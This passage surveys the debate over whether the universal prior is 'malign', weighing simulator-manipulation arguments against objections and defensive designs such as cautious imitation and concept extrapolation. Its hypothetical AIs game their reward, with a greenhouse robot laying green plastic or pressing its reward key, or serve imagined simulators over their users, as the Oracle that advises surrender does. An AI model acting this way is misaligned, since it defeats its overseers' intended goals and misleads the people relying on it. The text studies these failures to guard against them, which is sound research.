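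Yudkowsky describes a version of the argument in which the AI system itself reasons about distant superintelligences. Many proposals define the system's goal by what causes its data, such as "do what the programmers who press these keys really want". If the system concludes that it is probably in a simulation, "the programmers" refers to whatever the simulators have put behind the keys. The immediate harm comes from the system's own beliefs, so it can occur even if no superintelligence runs any simulations.

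This complicates Hibbard's proposal to define reward on a model of the world, because the goal then depends on which world the robot believes it is in. Yudkowsky therefore suggests caution about designs that lack a check based directly on what the system senses, so that false beliefs alone could cause a catastrophe. Simulators can't change whether the designers press a key in the real greenhouse, but if the keypress alone defines the reward, the robot again has a reason to press the key itself.

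## Objections to the malign-prior argument, and the replies

Michael Cohen, one of the designers of the sealed-room agent, disputes the premise that simulated beings can find an output rule and control what it reads. Cohen pictures the universal computer as a machine that takes random bits from an input tape, calculates on two work tapes and prints on an output tape that it never reads back. Nothing on the output tape can affect a world simulated on the work tapes, so that world's inhabitants never learn what the machine has printed, or whether it has printed anything.

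In Cohen's example, the machine has ten internal states and reads one bit from each of the other three tapes, which gives 80 possible cases. In each case it may write a 0, write a 1 or leave the output tape alone. Inhabitants who had worked out everything else about the machine would still face 3^80 equally probable output rules. Singling one out takes about 127 bits, and neither intelligence nor effort improves a guess among equally probable options. Cohen also doubts that sensible beings would stake much on such a guess. A sensible player offered either a certain reward of 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1 takes the 0.9, rather than tossing a coin and then acting as though the uncertain reward were sure to be 1.

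Christiano replies that the same uncertainty applies to the honest program. If physics were the Game of Life, a camera's record would be a pattern of magnetised spots on a moving hard drive, and a machine would need many extra instructions to find and decode it. The inhabitants can choose data that are easier to read. They could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, control the highest-energy events in their universe, build a quadrillion cameras, or do all three at once. Most output rules print garbage, so the inhabitants can ignore them. They need only control the output of rules with more total weight than the rules that read the user's camera.

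A wrong guess about the output rule also does the inhabitants little harm. Suppose the user has seen 0110 and the inhabitants want the user to expect a 1 next, so they write 01101. If the output rule swaps 0s and 1s, the program prints 10010. This doesn't match the user's data, so the program drops out of the prediction rather than making the user expect a 0.

Christiano adds that a civilisation can use far fewer resources on average, with little loss of influence, by trying only some of the time. If it tries with a probability of 1%, its programs lose about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objects that the benefit falls in the same proportion, just as someone who buys a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1% pays $1 on average but gets the shoes only one time in a hundred. But influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. If manipulative programs outweigh the honest program by 1,000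 to 1, they have 99.9% of the total weight, and if half of them give up, the rest still have 99.8% of what remains. With the 30-bit lead from the greenhouse example, trying 1% of the time would still leave the manipulative programs ahead by about ten million to one.

Cohen partly conceded the point about ignorance. The inhabitants do know that their program's output is simple to describe, given their world. Writing a particular string of 1,000 bits somewhere makes the output slightly more likely to contain it. Cohen still thought this gives them very little precision.

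### A program that selects important data directly

Cohen's better objection is that the prior contains a competitor. The simulators owe their advantage to the anthropic update, which restricts attention to data that someone uses for important decisions. A short program might make the same selection without any inhabitants, by searching through possible worlds for such data and printing what it finds. No one inside that program would have a reason to deceive the user at a critical moment. Both programs would need the same further bits to single out one greenhouse among all important data, so Cohen compares only what comes before that step:

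| What the program has to specify | Cohen's estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life evolves | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't begun by then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess a usable output rule | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive the user later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the manipulative program | 96 | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

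On these estimates, the direct search outweighs the manipulative program by 66 bits. Christiano replied that if a short program can search for important predictions, another can search for messages that civilisations designed to attract such a search, and he expected those messages to be easier to specify than "an important prediction". Cohen agreed that this would make the manipulative program much shorter, and thought the two searches might be within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length.

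The comparison must still include the bits needed to specify the manipulators' decisions. Cohen's 15 and 5 bits imply that about one civilisation in a million tries to deceive anyone, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. With those 20 bits included, the direct search would lead by 5 to 35 bits. But a search for deliberate messages may already pick out the civilisations that want to send them, and the lead could then disappear. So simulators aren't powerless just because they don't know the output rule. Whether they win depends on the lengths of two programs that nobody has written, and a change of 20 bits in either estimate could reverse the result.

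A reward function also needs a rule that delivers the description of each situation to the simulated world. The inhabitants have to work out this rule too, but an input can leave traces in their world, so they can study it in a way they can't study the output. Christiano had thought less about programs with inputs, but didn't expect them to change the conclusion.

### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

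The simulators live in a computable world, while the prior they want to influence is uncomputable. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asks what the simulators could look for when they search other universes for users of the prior. No program can simulate a universe whose inhabitants have the exact prior. If the users have a computable approximation instead, the simulators can study it, but their influence on the exact prior may not carry over to the approximation.

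One difficulty is speed. To see what a user's predictor will read from the simulators' world, the simulators have to simulate the user's universe, the predictor inside it and, among all the programs the predictor runs, their own world again. Each layer includes irrelevant galaxies and programs, so the innermost copy runs far behind the original. By the time the simulation shows the predictor reading a bit, the simulators' chance to choose that bit is long past.

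A predictor that people can use must also return answers in limited time, so it will tend to favour fast programs. Programs that wait for life to evolve and then simulate other universes are extremely slow. According to nostalgebraist, simulators can therefore work out the priors that such predictors use but can't influence them, and although they can influence the universal prior, they can't work it out because it is uncomputable.

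Participants replied that the simulators can reason about other worlds without running them in full. One argued that an expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals of competence officials will trust, without creating copies of the government and the other nine experts. Another imagined several people who are each given different facts about a pyramid and asked to find its volume. Someone good at geometry can tell what each of them will be able to conclude without modelling their thoughts.

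These examples show that a being can predict a system without reproducing it, but the simulators have to predict something that depends on their own choice. Nostalgebraist suggests that treating an approximate prior as exact might fail in the same way as treating air as frictionless. Ignoring friction removes the thin boundary layer around an aircraft wing, and the calculated forces are then badly wrong however small the real friction is. An approximate prior contains simulators who use a coarser approximation, which contains simulators who use a still coarser one, and nobody has worked out what happens as this series continues.

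One participant replied that errors in the deep layers often matter little. Chess programs, for example, play well even if they assume that moves far in the future are random. Another participant doubted that this helps if the simulators react to the prediction they are trying to change. In mathematical models that allow such loops, a prediction that would defeat itself becomes a random mixture, so a message sent this way might be noise. The answer was that some loops still carry information. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with their own prediction, learning that the action is one of those two conveys 99 bits.

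A better reply for the exact prior is that uncomputability gives the honest program no advantage. Charlie Steiner, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, imagined in 2022 that someone finds a device that answers questions about the universal prior. Simulators can run that person's universe as far as the first question and record the data behind it. They can't calculate the answer, but they can continue with a separate simulation for every possible answer. Specifying the right branch takes one bit for each bit of the answer. The honest program needs the same number of bits, because the answer looks like noise to every computable program.

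Steiner concluded that the prior is malign but that this hardly matters, because nobody has a device that can compute it and practical methods ignore programs they can't run. Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to be important in realistic cases. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself is using its computing power badly, and its designers would want to correct that anyway. So the argument about the exact prior still stands, but it doesn't show that a machine someone could build would have the same problem.

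Kosoy disagrees with that reassurance. The simulators' world can influence a predictor that doesn't run it, because the predictor can form beliefs about simulators by abstract reasoning, as people do when they discuss the subject. Relying on the predictor being unable to do this is dangerous, because a more capable predictor might succeed.

### Would it be a mistake to believe in the simulators?

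Kosoy illustrates the danger with a story in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being easily learns the laws of that world, but can't explain why it is the summoned being instead of a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It then works out which simple universes contain civilisations that simulate other universes. Many of these civilisations would choose to simulate a summoned being at a decisive moment, so the hypothesis that it is in a simulation explains why it is that being, which the laws of physics did not. The being decides that the simulators are its true summoners and starts serving them.

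The malign-prior argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Kosoy thinks the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to reason about other universes, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. Such hypotheses need an output rule to connect the world with what the agent sees, and the simulators save most of their bits on that rule.

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also removes the universal prior from the argument. Suppose people have built an Oracle, a highly intelligent machine that honestly predicts what they will observe. They ask it whether, ten years later, their president will approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its territorial demands. Ordinary reasoning favours war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at such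 a moment takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated moments for each real one, and that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens' more than ours. Simulators with such values would show the president approving if the people give in, so the Oracle predicts approval for giving in.

A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. The farmer and the Oracle have different evidence, because simulations that use little compute contain the Oracle and only the parts of the farmer's life that the Oracle observes.

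One might reply that the Oracle makes no mistake. If most observers in its position are in simulations, it should believe that it is in one. Wyeth used to think this about the universal prior. If the Oracle is reasoning correctly when it takes the simulators seriously, we should take them seriously too, and the supposed attack is just an accurate belief. Kosoy accepts that some evidence would justify such a belief. For example, it would be rational to reason about the simulators if their preferences explained the exact value of a physical constant that nothing else could explain.

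Several commenters on Matolcsi's argument doubted that an Oracle could learn what simulators want. One argued that a simulation could contain anything, so being in one reveals nothing about the values of whoever runs it. Matolcsi replied that a sufficiently intelligent machine could probably learn something about those values, and that a slight tendency would be enough. Simulators with different goals might also all want people to hand power to an AI system that works out what simulators want and serves them all.

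Honesty alone doesn't protect the user in Matolcsi's story. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), including Cohen, propose a predictor without goals. They would train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a prior on the data, and would never reward it for the effects of its answers. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which such training is very unlikely to produce by accident. But Matolcsi's Oracle would be dangerous even if it matched the posterior exactly, because the posterior itself favours the simulators.

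Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the posterior and that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong. They add a guardrail that withholds answers if the predicted harm is too high, but the same predictor estimates that harm, so an Oracle that predicts simulators will punish war would also rate war as the harmful choice. Their prior covers statements in natural language instead of all programs, and it is not yet known how much weight it would give to simulators.

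Wyeth changed position on the argument because the universal prior isn't conditioned on its data coming from a place with a computer, so hypotheses about simulators get undeserved credit for explaining why a computer is there. Wyeth compares this to someone who thinks it unlikely that they would be a thinking being rather than a rock, and concludes that a thinking creator must have wanted company.

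The invented program lengths in the greenhouse example show how much this can matter. The simulators' program was 520 bits long and the honest one 550, but the simulators had shortened theirs by 155 bits by ignoring places where nobody uses a universal prior. A reasoner that already knows it runs on a computer would subtract the same 155 bits from the honest program's length. The honest program would then count as 395 bits long, which is 125 bits shorter than the simulators' program instead of 30 bits longer.

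Large numbers of simulations could still change the answer, as in Matolcsi's story. A trillion equally accessible simulations are worth about 40 bits. This is too little to overcome a lead of 125 bits, but it could be decisive in Wei Dai's version, where the honest program and the program for each simulation are about equally long. The Oracle's belief is correct if those simulations exist, so improving its prior should not remove it. But the universal prior is wrong to give simulators credit for explaining where its data come from, and a better prior could remove that credit.

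### How slowly an expectation of interference fades

Simulators influence a prediction only if the user expects them to interfere. Each time they could have interfered but didn't, the hypothesis that they will interfere loses some weight. The simulators Wei Dai describes can keep restarting their copies from the user's latest observations, but Wyeth points out that a complete hypothesis also has to specify when they interfere.

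*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a limit on such false expectations. In a deterministic world, the probabilities a mixture gives to outcomes that don't happen add up to at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. The same limit applies from any later day onward, with w as the weight on that day. An honest program that is 30 bits behind has a weight of about 2^(−30), so the false probabilities from now on can add up to at most about 20.8.

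That is a small total, but the simulators can spread it over a long time. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis predicts a 1% chance of interference every day. On a quiet day it gives the true outcome a probability of 0.99 and loses 0.0145 bits. Its lead disappears after 2,069 days:

| Expected interference | Loss each time nothing happens | How long a 30-bit lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance every day | 0.0145 bits | 5.7 years |
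| 50% chance at one important decision a year | 1 bit | 30 years |
| 1% chance at one important decision a year | 0.0145 bits | About 2,100 years |
| Certain, but only on one later date | None before that date | Until that date |

A hypothesis with a fixed date for interference has to specify that date. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss a related effect in the universal prior. After n ones in a row, the probability that the next symbol is a zero is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. Fewer than 2^k numbers have a description shorter than k bits, so dates with short descriptions become rare. Wyeth concludes that the user should eventually learn that no interference is coming.

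"Eventually" can be very late. Let g(n) be the length of the shortest description of any date from day n onward. As n grows, g(n) grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that also does so. Suppose some computable function f grew without limit and never exceeded g. Then "the first day n for which f(n) is above k" would describe a day in about 2 log2(k) bits plus a constant. But g(n) is at least f(n), so every description of that day must be longer than k bits, which is a contradiction for large k. So some programs that wait for a late but simple date keep most of their weight for an enormous time.

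Most of those dates are too remote to help anyone who wants to influence a decision this century. Rathmanner and Hutter also note that round numbers become less special if the observer isn't sure how many observations it has made. The dangerous moments are more likely to be events with short descriptions, such as the first time a civilisation relies on a universal prior for an irreversible decision. Years of uneventful greenhouse records provide little evidence about what will happen then.

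A hypothesis about simulators can keep its weight even longer if they make threats than if they make promises. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant imagined simulators who promise a reward for obedience. If the user obeys and no reward comes, the hypothesis loses weight. But if the simulators threaten to punish disobedience, a user who always obeys never tests the threat. Leike and Hutter's robot stays on its charging dock forever for the same reason.

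The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed giving the predictor a great deal of data before anyone relies on it, so that the malign hypotheses lose their weight. In the long run, Solomonoff induction predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so inhabitants who keep using their influence must lose it. Christiano replied that they can wait and deceive the user only on important decisions where no one can check the answer in time. Wentworth then restated the requirement, saying that the designers must be able to tell which answer is right in every class of problems that the inhabitants can recognise, so that the training data can include such problems.

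For ordinary predictions, programs lose weight when their predictions turn out false. This is a real defence, though nobody knows how long it takes. It fails for an extrapolated reward, because a program that assigns false values only to unlabelled situations could keep its 30-bit lead forever.

### Deciding to ignore the simulators

An agent that believes in simulators might still refuse to do what they want. Matolcsi thinks the main mistake in the Oracle story was asking for a probability when the people cared about consequences. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real decision, and the real decision affects a trillion times as much as a simulated one. The odds are then a million to one in favor of being in a simulation. But weighted by what is at stake, the real decision counts a million times more than all the simulated ones together, so the people should act as though they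 were in the real world.

Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to personal decisions. While alone at a desk writing about simulations, Matolcsi thought there was a decent probability of being in a short simulation that might end with a message of thanks in the sky. But Matolcsi wouldn't accept a $100 bet on seeing the message, because if it appeared, the world would be about to end and the winnings would be worthless.

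Others propose that the agent adopt a policy of never giving in to threats from simulators, since simulators who understand this have no reason to simulate it. Christiano accepts that the argument depends on such questions, because no civilisation will try to influence the prior if none thinks that its actions affect what the user believes.

The usual reply is that every decision theory needs a description of the agent's situation, and the agent gets that description from its prior. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant objected that manipulative hypotheses don't look like enemies to the agent that has them: "They're just beliefs about the way the world is." The agent may come to expect terrible results from most of its available actions. Its designers can't just tell it to disregard simulations, because they would first have to define exactly which programs count as simulations.

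This reply is too strong for an agent that already has the right utility function, because that agent can still act as Matolcsi recommends. But an agent that is still learning its reward has no independent way to measure what is at stake. In the greenhouse, one surviving program rewards healthy plants, and another returns whatever rewards its inhabitants choose. Suppose both give rewards between 0 and 1, and the manipulative program leads by 30 bits, which gives it about a billion times the weight. If its inhabitants choose a reward of 1 for building a certain machine and 0 for tending the plants, building the machine has an average reward of almost 1, while tending the plants has an average reward of about one in a billion.

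Someone would have to count the honest program's rewards about a billion times more heavily to make the robot tend the plants. The robot can't justify this by saying the real world matters more, because it uses the reward function to decide what matters. Refusing to give in to threats doesn't help either, because the robot doesn't experience a threat. The simulators' wishes are already part of what it takes its own goal to be.

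Christiano agrees that a better decision theory solves some of the problem, but he sees something like the universal prior in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function from data. The decision-theoretic objection therefore works for agents that already know what they value, which is the information reward extrapolation was supposed to provide.

### What the simulators would need

Wyeth's post is the latest of the ten in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate as of February 2026. It lists what would have to be true of the simulators' universe:

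1. Its laws and starting conditions have a short description.
2. Intelligent life evolves there. If the program had to define intelligence explicitly, a direct pointer to the user would be shorter.
3. Life evolves fairly early, because a very late moment may take many bits to specify.
4. The inhabitants care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
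5. They have enough computing power to run many simulations.
6. They can coordinate with other simulators, or at least don't cancel out one another's influence.

The user's universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, so that simulators are likely to include it. The user must be able to reason about the simulators, even though an exact calculation is probably impossible.

Requiring the simulators to meet six conditions weakens the argument less than it might seem. If half of all otherwise suitable worlds meet each condition, independently, then one in 64 meets all six, a penalty of only six bits. A condition that no world meets is far more serious, because no number of worlds will make up for it. This would be the case if no computable civilisation can predict an uncomputable prior's users well enough, or if every advanced civilisation recognises that caring about other universes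 is a mistake.

The simulators' motive for manipulating the prior is especially uncertain. One critic argued that they would have to share their influence with countless rivals, so they might prefer to spend their computing power on happy copies of themselves. Christiano replied that this can't make the prior benign, because if few civilisations try to manipulate it, each attempt gains a lot of influence, which gives others a reason to join in. The gains become small only once manipulators already have most of the prior's weight.

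But this assumes that the simulators can deceive others without being deceived themselves. In the discussion of their post, nostalgebraist pointed out that simulated civilisations are also trying to work out which universe they are in. If they all send false outputs, they spend resources creating a multiverse where beings like themselves can't trust their own predictions. Christiano expects civilisations to make bargains that avoid wasteful competition. They might agree to share the influence, or to give up manipulation altogether.

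Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Even if every condition holds, the simulators' hypothesis has no overwhelming advantage at the start, and it loses weight the longer no interference occurs. Any real robot would also use an approximation to which the argument may not apply. The guess is reasonable for a system that predicts camera pictures, because its predictions are soon checked, but it has less support for an extrapolated reward, where the simulators' early advantage may not fade.

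## Other priors, and acting on several rewards at once

The simulators in the malign-prior argument make most of their savings in bits on the output rule, which reads the data off their world. This suggests changing the prior, either so that hypotheses need no output rule or so that human judgement decides which hypotheses are plausible. Another approach leaves the prior alone but has the system keep several candidate rewards instead of relying on the leading one. The system requests labels where the candidates disagree and acts on its own only where they agree.

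### Hypotheses about the world instead of one observer's data

In Filan's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy uses the example of a towel thrown over an AI system's camera to show what is odd about hypotheses that predict one observer's data. Such a hypothesis can include the rule "when all the pixels are black, a constant of physics changes" with very little added length, because a black picture is easy to describe in terms of pixels. A physicist would dismiss this rule at once, because one covered camera takes a very long description in terms of particles. The exception in "the plants are healthy, except when the lens is muddy" adds little length for the same reason.

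Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from the world instead:

1. Each hypothesis covers the possible states of the physical world and the possible outputs of every program. It also links the two, for example by saying that the number on a screen equals the output of a certain program.
2. A calculation called the bridge transform works out which programs the world runs. It compares the world in which a program outputs 0 with the world in which it outputs 1. If the two look different, the world runs that program.
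3. The agent looks for its own code. If the world would differ depending on which hand the agent raises on seeing a red room, then the hypothesis predicts that the agent sees a red room.
4. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss, where the loss depends on which programs run and what they output.

In this theory, beliefs are sets of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by how well it does under the worst distribution in the set. With a single distribution, the bridge transform would imply that the world runs more or less every program. Sets also help when no hypothesis is fully correct. In Kosoy's example, an ordinary Bayesian who is wrong about the odd-numbered bits of a sequence may fail to learn a simple pattern in the even-numbered ones. An agent whose set allows anything in the odd positions can still learn the pattern.

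The theory deals with manipulation better than the universal prior does. No hypothesis needs an output rule, so simulators can no longer gain an advantage by specifying one in fewer bits, a saving that Kosoy suggests might be a hundred bits. Manipulative hypotheses are still in the prior, but without the enormous extra weight this saving gave them. The theory also doesn't count copies, so running a trillion identical simulations of the robot gives the robot no extra reason to think it is in a simulation.

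Kosoy conjectures that agents in the same universe would come to agree, because they no longer treat their own point of view as special. If so, a machine wouldn't conclude that it was in a simulation when the people around it had no reason to. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Kosoy and Appel's article gives no bounds on the agent's loss, though Kosoy expects simple ones to hold when a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in.

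The other problems remain, because the agent still needs a simplicity prior and therefore a description language. Kosoy would build the prior much as Solomonoff did, so it would be uncomputable unless the designers restricted the hypotheses.

Someone also has to choose the loss function, and the labels don't determine it any better than before. "Healthy plants" would have to mean that the world runs certain computations, such as the processes inside a growing tomato. This kind of agent values a simulated tomato as much as a real one, so the greenhouse robot might fill a computer with simulated tomatoes and let the real ones wither.

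The agent also can't want a program not to run. It's always possible that a more detailed description of the world would show the program running, and an agent that plans for the worst case has to assume that it is. So the robot could want tomatoes to grow, but it couldn't want blight not to grow. Kosoy calls this the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

### A prior taken from human judgement

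Christiano traces the malign prior to a different mistake, which is that people use the universal prior without believing that the world is the output of a random program. Intelligent beings inside a program can work out a better prior and so take control of the predictions. Christiano proposes giving the system a prior that people endorse and that such beings couldn't easily improve on.

The proposal, "learning the prior", begins with data that consist of questions x and answers y. Let Z be a text containing background facts, models and estimates. A person judges how plausible Z is, and also predicts answers on the assumption that Z is true. The system looks for the text with the highest value of

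log Prior(Z) + the sum over the data of log P(y | x, Z),

where both probabilities come from the person. It then answers new questions as the person would after accepting that text. A neural network imitates the person's predictions, because nobody could make all of them by hand. This doesn't bring the network's own prior back in, since the designers can ask the person about as many of the new questions as they like. The network then never has to generalise to an unfamiliar kind of question.

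In the greenhouse, Z might contain the sentence "a 1 means that the plants are healthy" or "a 1 means that the picture is green". Both fit all the labels, so the sum is the same. If the gardener finds the first sentence a thousand times more plausible, it scores about ten bits better. The designers ask someone directly, so they no longer have to choose a description language and hope that it favours plants.

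Mistaken labels can still undo this. If the tolerated error rate is 1%, a text that predicts the supervisor's mistakes gains about 6.6 bits over the intended reward with each mistake. Five mistakes are then enough to reverse the result, even if the gardener prefers the intended reward by 30 bits.

The system avoids uncomputability because it doesn't search through all programs, but searching through long texts may be harder than training a network in the usual way. Using a text that a person can read also limits the system to roughly human predictions. Christiano proposes letting Z grow into a library too large for anyone to read. AI systems would debate what it implies and quote short passages for a person to judge. It is not yet known whether such debates lead to correct judgements. The imitating network might also give a disastrous answer so rarely that the mistake never shows up in training.

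If the method works, it would exclude simulators because the gardener would find it very implausible that the simulators' wishes determine the labels. But nobody has shown that the gardener would still find this implausible when the text is a library and other machines argue about its contents.

### Predictors that include themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) modifies AIXI so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its observations and rewards. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", which describe how the agent and its surroundings develop together, and simpler universes get more weight. The agent then chooses the action with the best expected result.

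This matters when agents resemble one another. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world will defect, because defecting yields a higher reward whatever the other does. An agent that predicts itself treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it cooperates.

The main technical result is that there is a predictor that can consistently model universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Solomonoff induction can't do this, because it is uncomputable and so isn't among its own hypotheses. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the new predictor's forecasts converge to the truth, but this guarantee covers only what the agent observes.

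The framework addresses cooperation but doesn't by itself protect against manipulation. A universe still has to produce one agent's history of actions and percepts, so simulators can still benefit from a short output rule. The framework might even help them. Nostalgebraist objected that simulators couldn't work out what an uncomputable prior will predict, but simulated beings who could consult the same predictor as the user might be able to. The reward is still part of what the agent perceives, so a greenhouse robot of this kind would have the same reason as AIXI to press the key itself.

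### Asking where the candidates disagree

A laboratory made microscope slides of different kinds of insect on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the insects apart very accurately from the size of the bubbles in the slides. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues use this case in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* to illustrate a problem they call inductive ambiguity identification. They want a system to notice when its training data leave a question open, and to ask a person only when the answer matters.

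Active learning already does something similar. The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and asks about examples on which these hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues find the existing guarantees too weak, because most assume either that the set of hypotheses is very simple or that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A robot breaks the second assumption whenever its actions create new kinds of situations. Another method outputs a set of answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which isn't enough if a single error could be disastrous.

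We can calculate a limit on how many questions the greenhouse robot asks. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, all labels are correct, and the intended reward is 300 bits long. The robot asks whenever the candidates predicting 0 and the candidates predicting 1 each hold at least a share s of the remaining weight. Each answer removes at least a share s of that weight but never the intended reward. As with the earlier limit of 300 mistakes, this means that after n questions (1 − s)^n can't be below 2^(−300), the intended reward's starting weight.

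| The robot asks if the minority has at least | Most questions it can ask | Does it notice the plant program? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the weight | 20,700 | No |
| One part in two million | 416 million | Yes, if it is 20 bits behind |
| One part in two billion | 416 billion | Yes, if it is 30 bits behind |

With the 1% threshold, the robot lays the green plastic without asking. A threshold low enough to protect against simulators who lead by 30 bits could in principle require billions of questions. These are worst cases. With only the four reward functions from the original example, one label on a muddy lens makes the intended reward the clear leader. But the robot also has to know the weights, which are uncomputable, and it can't check an action against a program that its search hasn't found.

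### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong looks for a short list of candidate rewards that differ in ways people would recognise. In Filan's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a test with pictures of faces. Every smiling face in the training data has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". The system later receives pictures in which the expression and the word don't match. Concept extrapolation means detecting this mismatch and producing one candidate reward based on the expression and another based on the word.

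Even simple data contain many features. In another test, the system has to classify pictures of a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the system could also use any curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures help to identify which features to distinguish. If they often show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but if they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between the left and right halves.

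*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on the video game of that name, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The standard agent trained on 100,000 of these levels. When tested on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, it mostly kept going right.

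Their own agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving rewards. It compared what it saw with its training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person a typical picture for each candidate and asked which was right, then practised on the new levels using the chosen reward.

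| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard | 59.13% |
| Prudent | 65.42% |
| After one human choice | 71.70% |

The last agent would turn back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. This is good evidence that one bit from a person can resolve an ambiguity that 100,000 levels did not. But the test used only one game with two obvious candidates, and some of the gain may come from the extra practice. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it finds its candidates.

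In the greenhouse, the prudent method would correctly lead the robot to replant a withered bed rather than use plastic. Replanting scores 0.9 under both rewards, while plastic scores 1 under the camera reward and 0 under the plant reward, an average of 0.5. The method weights the two rewards equally, even though the camera program is 20 bits shorter. Judging each action by its lowest score would also favor replanting, since its lowest score is 0.9 and plastic's is 0.

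But the result then depends on which rewards are on the list. Suppose it also includes a manipulative reward that gives 1 for building a certain machine and 0 for anything else. If the other two candidates give 0 for building the machine, replanting still has the highest average, at 0.6. But every action's lowest score is now 0, so a robot that goes by the lowest score has no reason to do anything.

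Armstrong accepts that a reward describing the labels themselves always fits the training data best. He hopes that designers can recognise and exclude such rewards, and that the next-best candidate will be close to what they meant. He calls this a strong belief but has not proved it. Unlabelled pictures also wouldn't reveal a manipulative reward that differs from the intended one only in situations no picture shows.

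### Acting only where the likely models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves guarantees for a system that cautiously imitates a person. The system has a list of possible models of the person, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the person act.

1. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a top model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
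2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives to the person choosing that action.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and it uses what is left over to ask the person to act.

Suppose a bed in the greenhouse has withered and the robot has two top models of the gardener:

| | Replants | Lays green plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener wants healthy plants | 1 | 0 |
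| Gardener wants a green picture | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lowest probability | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot replants with probability 0.3 and asks the gardener with probability 0.7. It never lays the plastic, even if the second model has a million times as much weight, provided α is small enough to keep the first model on the list. Under the same condition, a manipulative model that leads by 30 bits can make the robot ask more often, but can't make it do anything the correct model rules out.

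The guarantee depends on one assumption: the true model of the person must be among the hypotheses. If it has prior weight w, the chance that it always stays among the top models is at least 1 − α/w. When it does, the system's choices converge to the person's, and anything the person would never do stays impossible. The system also asks less and less often. If q is the probability of asking at a given step and A the number of possible actions, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

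A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

This bound is extremely loose. Suppose the robot has watched the gardener long enough for w to rise to 1/2, and the designers set α to 0.005 so that the true model stays on the list with at least 99% probability. With two actions, the bound is 960 million. At 100 decisions a day, the robot could ask every time for about 26,000 years without exceeding the bound.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues gave a much better result than the theorem's bound. A simulated travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. With α at 10^(−14), it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked at roughly 4% of those steps. The theorem's bound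 for this experiment is about 10^50 if all models start with equal weight.

Cohen and colleagues admit that no computer model matches a real person exactly, so the true model may well be missing from the list. They also can't say in general how small α should be, because that depends on w, which in turn depends on the description language. If a change of language makes the true model 20 bits longer, w shrinks by a factor of about a million, and the designers need an α about a million times smaller for the same guarantee. The method is computable, though, if the list includes only programs that run in linear time.

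### Staying close to an imitator

Imitation alone limits a robot to what the gardener does. Developers of language models often start with a model that predicts human text, then train it further for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new system's behaviour gives that it isn't the original. If the new system always takes an action that the original would take one time in a thousand, that adds about ten bits to the penalty.

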